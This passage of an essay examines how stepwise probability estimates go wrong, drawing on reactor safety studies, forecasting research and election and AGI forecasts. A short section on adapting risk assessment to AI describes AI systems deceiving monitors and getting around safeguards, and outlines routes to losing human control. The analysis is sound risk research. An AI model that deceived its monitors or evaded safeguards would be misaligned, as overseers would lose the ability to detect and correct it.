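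This is encouraging, but the formula takes a weighted average, whereas a stepwise estimate multiplies a chain of premises. In the earlier example, six conditions that are each 80% likely given the ones before have a product of 26%. If a forecaster makes an independent random error of about 10 percentage points on each condition, the error in the product is about 8 points, slightly less than the error on each condition. But if the forecaster is too pessimistic or too optimistic by 10 points on all six, the product becomes 12% or 53%. In a weighted average, the same 10-point error in both conditional probabilities would move the answer by only 10 points. A chain is therefore more sensitive to a bias that affects every premise, and an expert with a general outlook on AI probably has such a bias.

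### Red marbles

People who estimate a chain directly make a different mistake. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between bets. One bet paid if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another paid if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning is 0.9^7, or 48%. A third bet paid if they drew at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with 10% red marbles. Most people preferred the first bet to this one, although the third bet has a 52% chance of winning.

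This is probably because people start from the probability of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and do not move far enough from it. They overestimate conjunctions, such as seven red draws in a row, and underestimate disjunctions, such as at least one red draw in seven. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that an even cruder error was very common. People judged "A or B" less likely than one of the two events alone, which is impossible. The pattern suggested that they were averaging the two probabilities. Someone who averages a 10% risk and a 2% risk will put the chance of at least one of them at about 6%.

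A rule that multiplies or adds probabilities correctly removes these errors, which is an advantage of explicit models that can be established without outcome data. The errors also suggest that a p(doom) given directly is probably too high if catastrophe requires a long series of steps, and probably too low if there are many independent routes to it. But forecasters disagree about whether catastrophe is mostly conjunctive or disjunctive.

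Bar-Hillel's participants also knew the proportion of red marbles in each bag. They only had to combine the numbers, while a forecaster of AI catastrophe also has to estimate them.

### What a longer list does

The probabilities people give to the parts of a question depend on how it has been divided. Tversky and Koehler explain this in *Support Theory* (1994) by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. For example, people tend to give "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" a higher probability than "death due to an accident", although both descriptions cover the same deaths.

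The theory assigns each description a level of support, roughly the strength of the evidence for it that a person can call to mind. The judged probability of A, as opposed to B, is then:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the ways in which A could happen, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, generally increases s(A). Suppose "accident" has a support of 2 and "any other cause of death" has 8, so people give accidents a probability of 20%. If naming the types of accident raises their support to 3, the probability rises to 3/11, or 27%. Unpacking "any other cause of death" lowers it again. The probabilities of two opposite descriptions still add up to 100%, but when people judge three or more possibilities separately, the total is usually higher. This excess is smaller when people judge frequencies, so asking in how many of 1,000 futures something happens might help a little.

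The higher number may be more accurate because the list reminded the person of drowning, or less accurate because it led them to count the same vague worry several times. Support theory predicts a rise in both cases, and without a record of outcomes nobody can tell which number is better. The same uncertainty applies when someone puts AI catastrophe at 10%, reads a list of eight ways it could happen, and moves to 25%.

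In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) report a related bias, partition dependence. Decision analysts often ask experts to divide a probability of 100% among a list of possibilities that covers every outcome. Fox and Clemen think that people start by giving each listed possibility an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know, so their answers depend partly on how many possibilities the analyst has listed. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but it affected even leading experts in decision analysis.

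Knowledge about how AI catastrophe might happen is scarce, so a fairly strong pull towards equal shares seems likely.

### One opinion, three forecasts

This pull alone can make the same event look less likely when a forecaster splits it into required steps and more likely when they split it into alternative routes. Suppose a forecaster's considered view is that AI has a 20% chance of permanently taking control from humans this century. Assume, for illustration, that every number they give is a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on their considered view and 20% on an equal share among the listed options.

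A forecaster asked directly about takeover has two options, takeover and no takeover, so an equal split gives each 50%. The forecaster's answer is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50%, or 26%.

Now suppose an analyst splits the takeover into five required steps. If the steps are equally likely, a forecaster who thinks the takeover has a 20% chance should give each step 72.5%, since 0.725^5 is about 20%. Each step again has two options, so the pull towards 50% lowers the forecaster's answers to 68%, and 0.68^5 is only about 15%.

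Another analyst lists five mutually exclusive routes to takeover, plus "no takeover". The consistent answer is 4% for each route, or 20% in total. The analyst's answers shift toward an equal share among the six options, which is 16.7%. This raises each route to about 6.5% and the total for the five routes to about 33%.

| Form of the question | Consistent answers | Answers given | Resulting forecast |
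|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 20% | 26% | 26% |
| Five required steps | 72.5% each | 68% each | 15% |
| Five alternative routes | 4% each | 6.5% each | 33% |

The forecast more than doubles between the second row and the third, although the forecaster's opinion is the same and the arithmetic is correct. The error grows with more steps. With ten steps, the consistent answer is 85% for each, but the forecaster says 78%, and the product falls to 8%. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "multiple-stage fallacy". But the bias does not always lower the product, because the pull towards 50% raises the estimate for any step that the forecaster considers less likely than not.

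A simple precaution is to split the question both ways and compare the results. If one forecaster gets 15% from steps and 33% from routes, at least one set of numbers does not match what they think, and they have to find out which. MacGregor and Armstrong mention an earlier experiment in which people who had estimated a quantity by two methods mostly settled on something in between. That seems a sensible default here, although both estimates could be too high or both too low.

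### What the Good Judgment Project tested

Supporters of splitting often point to the habits of successful forecasters. The best evidence about those habits comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The team won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events, usually a month to a year ahead. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the results for the research group AI Impacts.

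The second of Tetlock's "ten commandments" for forecasters is to break a seemingly intractable problem into tractable parts. The list appears in *Superforecasting*, his popular book about the project, and he based it partly on the project's training material. Tetlock had watched good forecasters, but his advice does not establish that this habit made them good, because the best forecasters also scored higher on intelligence tests, knew more about politics, spent more time on each question and updated more often.

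The project also tested training by giving a module of about an hour to randomly selected participants. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of untrained participants in all four years. Because participants were assigned at random, the training very likely caused the improvement. However, the module taught many things, including how to use base rates, average several opinions, apply statistical models and avoid common biases. Trained participants also made more forecasts per question, which explains part of their advantage. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of splitting questions.

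The project also asked trained forecasters to tag their explanations with the principles they had used, and they tagged 69% of the explanations. Only the use of comparison classes, which means looking up how often similar things have happened before, had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. This is a correlation based on self-reports, so it is weaker evidence than the training experiment. Kokotajlo warns that the tournament does not directly show how useful comparison classes are for forecasting advanced AI, since its questions covered a few years at most.

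Comparison classes might still explain when splitting works. The students who estimated Polaroid film did better partly because splitting the question led them to things they roughly knew, such as the population and the size of a family. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that in practice a forecaster can look such figures up. Splitting a question about AI catastrophe should help in the same way if some of the parts have a track record, such as how often companies have delayed a product over safety concerns. If every part is as unprecedented as the whole, the question about Argentine immigrants is probably the closer comparison.

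## Reactor safety studies and their record

In the early 1970s, no commercial water-cooled reactor had ever melted its fuel, so nuclear engineers could not estimate the frequency of meltdowns by counting them. But pumps, valves and power grids had failed many times, and engineers could calculate the frequency of a meltdown from these smaller failures, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Several reactors have melted down since, so the method's results are among the few step-by-step estimates of a rare catastrophe that people can compare with what happened.

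The first full-scale example was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years at a cost of about $4 million. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and thought the true frequency might be up to five times higher or lower.

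### From a power cut to a melted core

Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so a plant that cannot cool its fuel will eventually melt it. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. One branch in WASH-1400 runs like this:

1. The plant loses power from the outside grid. Experience showed that this happened about 0.2 times per reactor-year, or once in five years.
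2. The auxiliary feedwater system, which should then carry heat away, fails. The probability is 0.00015.
3. Nobody restores outside power within about an hour. The probability is 0.2.

The frequency of all three is:

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 per reactor-year

That is one core melt in about 170,000 reactor-years. In WASH-1400, Rasmussen's team did the same multiplication for thousands of other sequences leading to a meltdown and added up the results.

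The second step is an example of a conditional probability. When the grid is working, auxiliary feedwater fails 4 times in 100,000. It fails almost four times as often in a power cut because some of its pumps then depend on diesel generators, and in this design two reactors shared one of the generators. An analyst who used the failure rate for a working grid would have estimated the sequence's probability at 1.6 in a million instead of 6 in a million.

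Analysts can use a fault tree to estimate the probability that a safeguard will fail, even if nobody has seen it fail. The tree starts with the failure and works backwards to its possible causes. An "and" gate means several things must fail together, and an "or" gate means any one of them is enough. Suppose a cooling system fails if both of its pumps break or if someone has left its only valve closed. If each pump breaks once in 100 tries, independently of the other, and the valve is closed once in 20,000, the probability that the system fails is about 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.00005, or 0.00015.

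### One flood, every backup

The multiplication in that example is valid only if the two pumps fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose a plant has three backup pumps, each of which fails once in 100 tries. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million tries. Now suppose that once in 10,000 tries, a flood both creates the need for the pumps and disables all three. The pumps then all fail about 101 times in a million, and the flood causes 100 of those failures. Making each pump ten times more reliable would lower the total only to about 100.

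Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is also harder to learn from than independent failures. The committee that reviewed WASH-1400 in 1978 pointed out that independent failures happen often enough for engineers to study them. In the example without the flood, the first two pumps would fail together about 100 times for each time that all three did. A flood may disable all three pumps without any earlier partial failures to warn engineers.

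Rasmussen's team knew about the problem but had little data on how often failures occur together. Where they could not calculate a probability, they sometimes took a low figure that assumed independence and a high one that assumed strong dependence, and used the geometric mean (the square root of their product). Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, showed how this affected the estimated probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, all fail to go in. One rod fails about once in 10,000 tries. If the rods are independent, all three fail once in a trillion tries. If one rod's failure makes the other two fail 1% of the time, all three fail once in a million. The geometric mean is one in a billion, whereas the ordinary average is about one in two million. Nothing about control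 rods justifies choosing one average over the other, and the reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

A test at a German reactor found the shutdown system out of order. From this one failure in 659 reactor-years, Lewis and colleagues estimated that shutdown systems fail four to five times as often as WASH-1400 had assumed. WASH-1400's method was indefensible, but its error was much smaller than the gap between the two bounds.

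### The review and the regulator's retreat

The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the committee, whose seven members included both critics and defenders of the study. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. Some of the study's assumptions were deliberately cautious, and it made little allowance for staff improvising in an emergency. But it dealt poorly with failures that share a common cause and might have missed whole accident sequences. It also extended results from two reactors to about a hundred. The committee was certain only that the error bounds, a factor of five, were "greatly understated".

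Lewis and colleagues did not object to subjective probabilities as such. Rasmussen's team had used them for individual steps, but nobody had given one for a core melt as a whole. Lewis and colleagues compared such judgements to racetrack odds, which match the results remarkably well over time because experienced people set them. They expected very large errors only for events nobody had any experience with, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel.

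In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded by withdrawing its endorsement of the study's executive summary. The summary had put an individual's risk of death from 100 reactors at one in five billion per year. The commission also agreed that the peer review had been inadequate and accepted the committee's conclusion that nobody should use the study's absolute risk figures uncritically.

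### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor in Pennsylvania stopped. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although engineers only discovered this years later. Very little radioactivity reached the public.

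The Three Mile Island accident combined a small leak, an unplanned shutdown and human error. WASH-1400 had identified all three as important, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator was not giving them enough attention. For this type of reactor, WASH-1400 had also found that small leaks contributed more to the probability of a core melt than the rupture of a large pipe, which had dominated safety discussions.

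The study's estimate of the overall core-melt frequency looks less accurate. American commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. At the estimated rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of having seen one by then was 2%. At one in 4,000, the pessimistic end of the stated range, it was about 10%. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found the study's probability for a release of this size consistent with the accident. A single accident is consistent with a wide range of frequencies, so this is a lenient test. Still, 2% is low enough to suggest that the estimate was too optimistic.

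The operators' intervention at Three Mile Island did much of the damage, which also weakens one argument that the estimate was too high. The Lewis committee had counted the staff's adaptability as a safety margin missing from the calculation. Staff at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had shown such adaptability in 1975, when they saved a reactor during a fire by improvising.

### How many meltdowns?

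In March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the grid, and a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators. Three reactors melted down. WASH-1400 contains nearly this sequence, the loss of outside power followed by the loss of the plant's own, and it was among the more important sequences in the study. But Rasmussen's team dismissed tidal waves in a few lines, judging that they posed "negligible risks" because designers had to allow for the largest waves expected at each site. The study's estimated frequency for the sequence did not include power losses caused by tsunamis.

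By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. How well the 1975 estimate did depends on what one counts:

| What counts as one event | Events through 2011 | Reactor-years per event |
|---|---|---|
| Accident: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 4,800 |
| Reactor destroyed in those accidents | 5 | 2,900 |
| Accident, leaving out Chernobyl | 2 | under 7,300 |
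| Reactor destroyed, leaving out Chernobyl | 4 | under 3,700 |
| Reactor destroyed, plus three earlier partial meltdowns | 8 | 1,800 |

People who leave out Chernobyl argue that its Soviet design had little in common with the reactors in WASH-1400. By the same reasoning, they should also leave out the operating years of other dissimilar reactors, so the figures in those rows are upper limits. The reactors in the three partial meltdowns, one at Fermi 1 in Michigan and two at Saint-Laurent in France, also differed in design from those in WASH-1400.

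The three reactors at Fukushima are harder to classify. They melted down for the same reason, so counting them as three independent trials would repeat the mistake about the flooded pumps. But the estimate was a frequency per reactor, which is a reason to count all three. The observed rate is about four times the estimate and just inside its range if Fukushima counts as one accident, or about seven times the estimate and outside the range if each reactor counts separately. If the true rate were one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the probability of three or more accidents in 14,500 reactor-years would be about 4%.

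Some of the study's defenders had expected its estimates to be too high rather than too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an industry-side reply to the Lewis committee, concluded that the study's results were most likely 12 times too high, and could be too low by a factor of four at most. It agreed with the committee that the error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) compared the estimated core-melt probability with the operating record of American reactors, then of the world's reactors, then of the world's plus the US Navy's. It argued that the estimate could not be too low. The naval reactors added many accident-free years, but the Lewis committee doubted that the naval record was relevant. Fukushima has made both papers' conclusions about the direction of the error look doubtful.

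An error of four- to sevenfold is nonetheless respectable for an event that had never happened to this kind of reactor. A direct estimate from the same field did worse. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a 1957 poll of experts put the frequency of an accident in which cooling, emergency cooling and containment all failed at around one in a million per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such accident in 14,500 reactor-years would be 1.5%, and Fukushima fits the description fairly well. The comparison favours the calculation, though it is rough because the experts had a particular accident in mind and almost no operating experience to go on.

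### Estimates for the Space Shuttle

For comparison, some direct estimates of risk at NASA were good. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the shuttle Challenger. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the probability of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. He noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

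The programme ended in 2011, having lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 70. The engineers' estimates were close to this rate, while the managers' were off by a factor of more than 1,000. One safety official at the launch site had started from the record of earlier rockets, which had failed 121 times in about 2,900 flights, or 1 in 25. He then used his judgement to lower this to about 1 in 100, to allow for improvements and the special care taken with crewed flights.

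A calculation can also simply restate what managers already believe. In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?*, Feynman describes a NASA document that gave a failure probability for each engine part, some as low as 1 in 10 million. He concluded that somebody had chosen the numbers so that they would add up to 1 in 100,000. The total was therefore worthless, even though anyone could reproduce it.

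### Ranking the weak points

Many engineers would reply that finding specific weaknesses mattered more than the total. The best example in WASH-1400 is a pair of valves that separated a reactor's cooling water, at very high pressure, from an emergency system built for about a quarter of that pressure. If both valves failed, the emergency system would burst outside the containment building and release radioactivity directly. WASH-1400 put the frequency at only 4 in a million per year, but this accident was the main contributor to the most serious releases. One valve could fail unnoticed, leaving only the other to hold back the pressure. In the report's calculations, a monthly test made the accident about 20 times rarer. By 1978, according to Lewis and colleagues, the affected plants had already dealt with the problem.

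This use of the model does not require an accurate total, because if every frequency in the study were five times too low, the valves would still be near the top of the list and the test would still help. The Lewis committee could therefore reject the error bounds and still recommend that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission use the method more. One committee member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give much confidence that meltdowns were far rarer than experience had already shown. The Commission now combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement in regulating plants.

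A ranking can still omit important risks. Rasmussen's team had first judged large fires unimportant. Then a fire at Browns Ferry burned through cables and disabled several supposedly independent safety systems at once. In 1982 the regulator published a search of 19,400 reports of plant events from 1969 to 1979 for signs of how close reactors had come to a meltdown. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* reports that the search found 52 significant events, with Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second. The original study had ranked an accident like Three Mile Island highly but dismissed large fires. The Union has also complained that later plant studies covered only damage to the core and ignored used fuel stored in pools.

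A good but incomplete ranking is still useful to someone deciding which safeguard to improve. Like the rankings from Dawes's formulas, however, it does not give a probability.

### Applying the method to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the engineers' method into a procedure for general-purpose AI systems. Assessors start with a structured list of a system's features, including its capabilities, knowledge of particular fields and available tools. They look for ways each feature could cause harm and trace the steps from the system to its effects on society. They also work backwards from possible harms to the features that could produce them, much as engineers use both event trees and fault trees. They then estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results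 into a report card.

The estimates are ranges, typically an order of magnitude wide. An assessor might place the probability of a harm between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 without having to choose a single figure such as 1 in 4,000. This seems wise after the dispute over WASH-1400's error bounds, but the true probability can still fall outside the range. The range also widens quickly when the probabilities of successive steps are multiplied. If each of four steps has a tenfold range, the highest possible product is 10,000 times the lowest.

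The larger difficulty is that the parts have no failure rates. Rasmussen's team could look up how often pumps, valves and grids failed, and where nuclear data were scarce they borrowed from other industries. The Lewis committee thought this was the best anyone could have done. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can break a modern AI system down into components like these. Its behaviour comes from training, and developers can change it with further training or a new release, so a failure rate measured this year may not apply next year. Most steps towards an AI catastrophe are less like a pump failure than like the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel, where the Lewis committee trusted judgement least.

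A capable AI system, unlike a valve, might also look for ways around its safeguards. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the assessor's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. This makes common-cause failures a central concern, because a system that can deceive one monitor can probably deceive another of the same kind. Multiplying the two monitors' failure rates would make the safeguards look much stronger than they are. Forecasts that multiply the probabilities of premises about AI have the same problem when the premises tend to be true or false together.

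In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) study how things could fail, as engineers do, but decline to give a probability of extinction. They distinguish several ways a catastrophe could begin, including AI systems with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse, organisational failures, and competition that pushes developers to deploy unsafe systems. They also separate three outcomes: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human control over the future. A system's autonomy matters a great deal when its goals are wrong but perhaps not at all when someone misuses it. Multiplying factors such as capability, autonomy and access into a single risk figure for every route would therefore hide the differences that matter for prevention.

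They also argue that each step needs its own argument. Showing that AI could cause a severe disaster does not show that nobody would survive it, because people live in many places and could adapt. Blocking one essential step makes that route safer but may not affect other routes.

This is a strong case against a single chain of factors, but a model of AI catastrophe could add up separate routes to each of the three outcomes, as WASH-1400 did for meltdowns. Sienicki and Sienicki can fairly object to giving every step a number when only a few steps have evidence. Refusing to give a total also has a drawback, because a government that has to divide its budget between AI safety and pandemic preparedness will still act as if the risk had some size.

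## The multiple-stage fallacy in two forecasts

In August 2015 Nate Silver, editor-in-chief of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published an article about the "six stages of doom" facing Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. The last two were collecting enough delegates and winning the party convention. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of getting through each stage. That makes the chance of getting through all six 0.5^6, or about 1.6%, and Silver put it at 2%. Trump won the nomination.

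The reactor engineers had failure records for pumps and valves, but Silver had to judge every stage himself, as forecasters of AI catastrophe do. He raised his estimate slowly. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes the later figures from his own review of the mistake: 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December and 12 or 13% in early January. Old Hickory's Weblog's *Nate Silver and predicting Trump* (2016) quotes him calling the early numbers "subjective odds" and regretting that they had not come from a statistical model. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) reproduces a passage in which he thought 2% or 5% had been too low but 10% or 15% would have been fine, so by his own reckoning the August estimate was at least five times too low.

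The neuroscientist Sam Wang, who ran a rival election site at Princeton, mostly agreed. Wang (2016) wrote in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* that the data had pointed towards Trump for a long time and that Silver had gone beyond the data. *Did data journalism lose*, another post on the same site, puts some of the blame on the six stages, because they committed FiveThirtyEight to a wrong path early on. If that is right, splitting the question into stages both produced a low number and made that number hard to give up.

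### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

When Trump had passed four of the six stages, prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. Silver's method would have given 25%, the chance of winning two more coin flips. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this gap to illustrate a kind of reasoning he had long distrusted, in which someone lists stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability and multiplies them into a small number. He named three errors:

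1. The forecaster does not update enough on the earlier stages. Each probability should assume that every previous stage has gone through, and people who know this still find it hard to imagine how much their opinion would change.
2. The forecaster ignores alternative routes, so that the list contains stages the outcome does not need.
3. The forecaster avoids extreme probabilities. With enough stages, moderate numbers can make anything look improbable, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add stages.

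Yudkowsky did not think missing routes to the nomination mattered much in Silver's case. He suspected that, when estimating Trump's chances in the spring contests, Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015, whom most experts did not take seriously, when he should have pictured a candidate who had already lasted until March.

### A strong candidate or a weak one

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a candidate is strong, in which case they pass each of six stages with probability 0.9. Otherwise they are weak and pass each stage with probability 0.3. Nobody knows in advance which kind of candidate they are watching. The chance of passing any one stage, considered alone, is:

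0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48

That is close to Silver's 50%, and 0.48^6 is 1.2%. But a strong candidate passes all six stages 53% of the time, and a weak one almost never does. The correct probability is:

0.3 × 0.9^6 + 0.7 × 0.3^6 = 0.16

Multiplying the separate probabilities therefore gives an answer 13 times too low. The correct conditional probabilities rise quickly, because each success makes it more likely that the candidate is strong:

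| Stages already passed | Chance that the candidate is strong | Chance of passing the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 48% |
| 1 | 56% | 64% |
| 2 | 79% | 78% |
| 3 | 92% | 85% |
| 4 | 97% | 88% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% |

The probabilities in the last column multiply to 16%, the correct figure. A forecaster who knows the rule but makes only half of each adjustment (56% instead of 64% for the second stage, 63% instead of 78% for the third, and so on) gets about 5%. So a forecaster can condition on every earlier stage, say so in writing, and still give an estimate that is too low by a factor of about three.

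The candidate's strength does for the six successes what the flood did for the failures of the three backup pumps.

### Nines reported as eights

The third error can arise without a hidden cause. Suppose the true conditional probability of each of six stages is 0.9, and a cautious forecaster reports 0.8 for each. Each estimate is only ten points too low, and few people would object to any of them, but their product is 26% when the true product is 53%.

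The more requirements an analyst lists, the more a small underestimate of each one lowers the total. If something has a 90% chance of happening and an analyst splits it into 24 equally likely requirements, each needs a probability of 99.6%. An analyst who gives each a 95% chance, which already sounds very confident, gets 29% for the whole.

Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence may be especially prone to this fallacy. The market price of 74% implied something like a 90% chance that Trump would collect the delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. Without the market, those numbers would have sounded reckless, since things that people call 90% likely tend to happen less than 90% of the time. One commenter on the essay objected that overconfidence from flimsy models is more common. Another replied that the two go together, because underconfidence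 about the parts produces an overconfident forecast for the whole. The arithmetic seems right, but how often forecasters are underconfident about the parts is an empirical question, and the essay offers two examples. Fox and Clemen's finding that people tend towards assigning equal probabilities to the listed outcomes gives the idea some support.

### In defence of multiplying

The chain rule still holds for any number of stages, so "fallacy" is a misleading name. It lets a critic dismiss an estimate for having many stages without finding a mistake in it.

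Yudkowsky called the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed the things that could go wrong and put a probability on each. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) answered Yudkowsky's charges one by one.

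His probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote had explained. The figure for the cryonics organisation going out of business, for example, covered only futures in which society had not collapsed. He saw scanning the brain and running it as a simulation as the main path to revival, and gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance. He conceded that his first version had so many entries for "other" problems that they alone had a 75% chance of causing failure, and said that he had fixed this in a later version. Support theory predicts this kind of inflation when someone lists ways to fail. He had wanted cryonics to work, and had chosen the probability at which he would sign up before building the model, so he was not a motivated sceptic.

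Kaufman mostly agreed with his critic on the hardest point, which is that it is very difficult to imagine having seen A, B and C happen and to adjust for the surprise. He accepted this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He had tried to make the adjustment. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that simulating him would be too expensive, because a world that had reached that step would probably have very cheap computers. But a comment under Yudkowsky's essay points to an adjustment that is easy to miss. If the early steps all went well, the most likely explanation is that cryonics had become large and successful, which would improve the odds at nearly every later step. Kaufman would have had to think of this explanation and then revise many of his probabilities to fit it.

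Kaufman also says that multiplying works well for businesses, which routinely estimate what share of people will become customers by estimating the share that gets through each step and multiplying. He says this does much better than guessing the overall rate. Suppose that 1,000 people visit a website, 200 of them open an order form and 20 of those pay. The rates are 20% and 10%, and the product is 2%. The second rate is already conditional on the first step, because the company counts only the people who opened the form. Stepwise estimates should do well wherever the steps can be measured like this. A forecaster of a single unprecedented event has to imagine that the earlier steps have happened before estimating the next one, which is the part Kaufman found hard.

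A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, quoted in the comments on the reposted essay, also defends the method, recalling that the project's top forecasters used it all the time and that nobody thought it inaccurate. This is one person's memory, and the project never isolated the effect of splitting questions into stages, but it counts against the idea that good forecasters avoid the method. Their questions usually closed within a year, so they found out fairly soon when their estimates for the stages were wrong.

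Trump's victory is weaker evidence than it seems. Events with a 2% chance happen one time in 50, and Silver's review notes the difficulty of judging a forecast from one event. The result favours a 12% forecast over a 2% forecast by a factor of six, which is real evidence but would not settle much between two methods. The market price after four stages is more informative because it tests the later conditional probabilities directly. Even so, Yudkowsky chose the example already knowing that it had gone badly, and he granted that a low probability in August might not have been crazy. Kaufman rightly asked for many more cases, including both successes and failures, but nobody seems to have collected them.

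### Why correlation matters more than missing routes

In most of the disputed forecasts, the outcome would be hard to reach without the listed stages, although critics of stepwise estimates often complain first about missing routes. Trump, for example, could hardly have become the nominee without delegates. Adding a missing route worth two percentage points to the six-stage example would change the answer far less than handling the correlation properly, which raises it from 1.2% to 16%.

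Some of the correlation comes from the forecaster's habits of thought. A person who believes that institutions usually cope will give low probabilities to several steps towards disaster, for reasons that look unrelated. If the first three steps happen anyway, the forecaster has reason to doubt the belief behind all the estimates. It is much easier to suppose that step three happened than to work out which general belief one would then have to give up.

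Another reason to adjust applies even if the steps have nothing in common. Suppose a trader bets against Microsoft's shares on Monday, Walmart's on Tuesday and Pfizer's on Wednesday, each time for a separate, well-researched reason, and loses all three bets. On Thursday the trader has a good argument for betting against Boeing. They learned nothing about aircraft from the losses, and they have no better theory of what Boeing is worth. They should still hesitate, because the people on the other side of their trades have been right three times in a row.

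In forecasts about AI, people usually put numbers on the premises because somebody else finds the conclusion likely. A sceptic who assumes that the first three premises come true is also assuming that their opponents were right three times. The sceptic should therefore move some way towards the opponents' number for the fourth premise, even without understanding how they reached it. Silver could have done this with the people who took Trump's chances seriously from the start.

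But the adjustment depends on how surprised the forecaster is. A forecaster who gave each of the first three premises 90% learns very little when they come true, and has no reason to defer to others. The correlation between stages can also be negative. An AI developer that notices three safety problems only after they have caused trouble, and fixes each one, has passed three stages, but this record is a reason to expect that it will miss the fourth problem too. Carlsmith discusses the fallacy in connection with his own six premises, and had to make such judgements for each one.

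### Ten conditions for 2043

In 2023 Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, and Ari Allyn-Feuer, who managed AI products at the drug company GSK, estimated the chance of transformative AGI before 2043 for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. The contest's demanding definition required AI that people can train quickly and cheaply to do almost any valuable job for about what a human worker costs. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer set the limit at $25 an hour. Their estimate concerns the arrival of a technology rather than a catastrophe, but it is among the clearest long stepwise estimates in the field, and they discussed the usual objections themselves.

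| Condition | Probability, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can pick up new work faster than people | 40% |
| An hour's worth of human work costs under $25 to run | 16% |
| Companies make good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and electricity production grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not get in the way | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising one | 90% |
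| No war derails progress | 70% |
| No pandemic does | 90% |
| No severe depression does | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The first five conditions together have a probability of 1.1%, and the last five reduce this by a little over 60%. The contest's judges had given their own estimates as about 10% to about 45%, so at least one side was badly wrong.

Sanders and Allyn-Feuer knew that each probability had to be conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. They said they would have put chip production far below 46% if they had not assumed that AI had already succeeded, since success would attract enormous investment. It is harder to say whether they adjusted enough. They thought the growth in chip production would be easy if the AI needed little computation and nearly impossible if it needed a great deal. But the third condition, cheap running costs, is most likely to hold if the AI needs little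 computation, so assuming it already rules out many of the futures in which the fifth condition, chip production, is difficult. The estimate for robots has a similar problem, because an AI that does research at lower cost than people do could help design them.

The final estimate is very sensitive to these conditional probabilities. If the first condition stays at 60% but the next four rise to 70%, 40%, 80% and 80%, the estimate becomes 4%, ten times higher. These numbers are only illustrative, but none looks absurd if the earlier conditions have come true.

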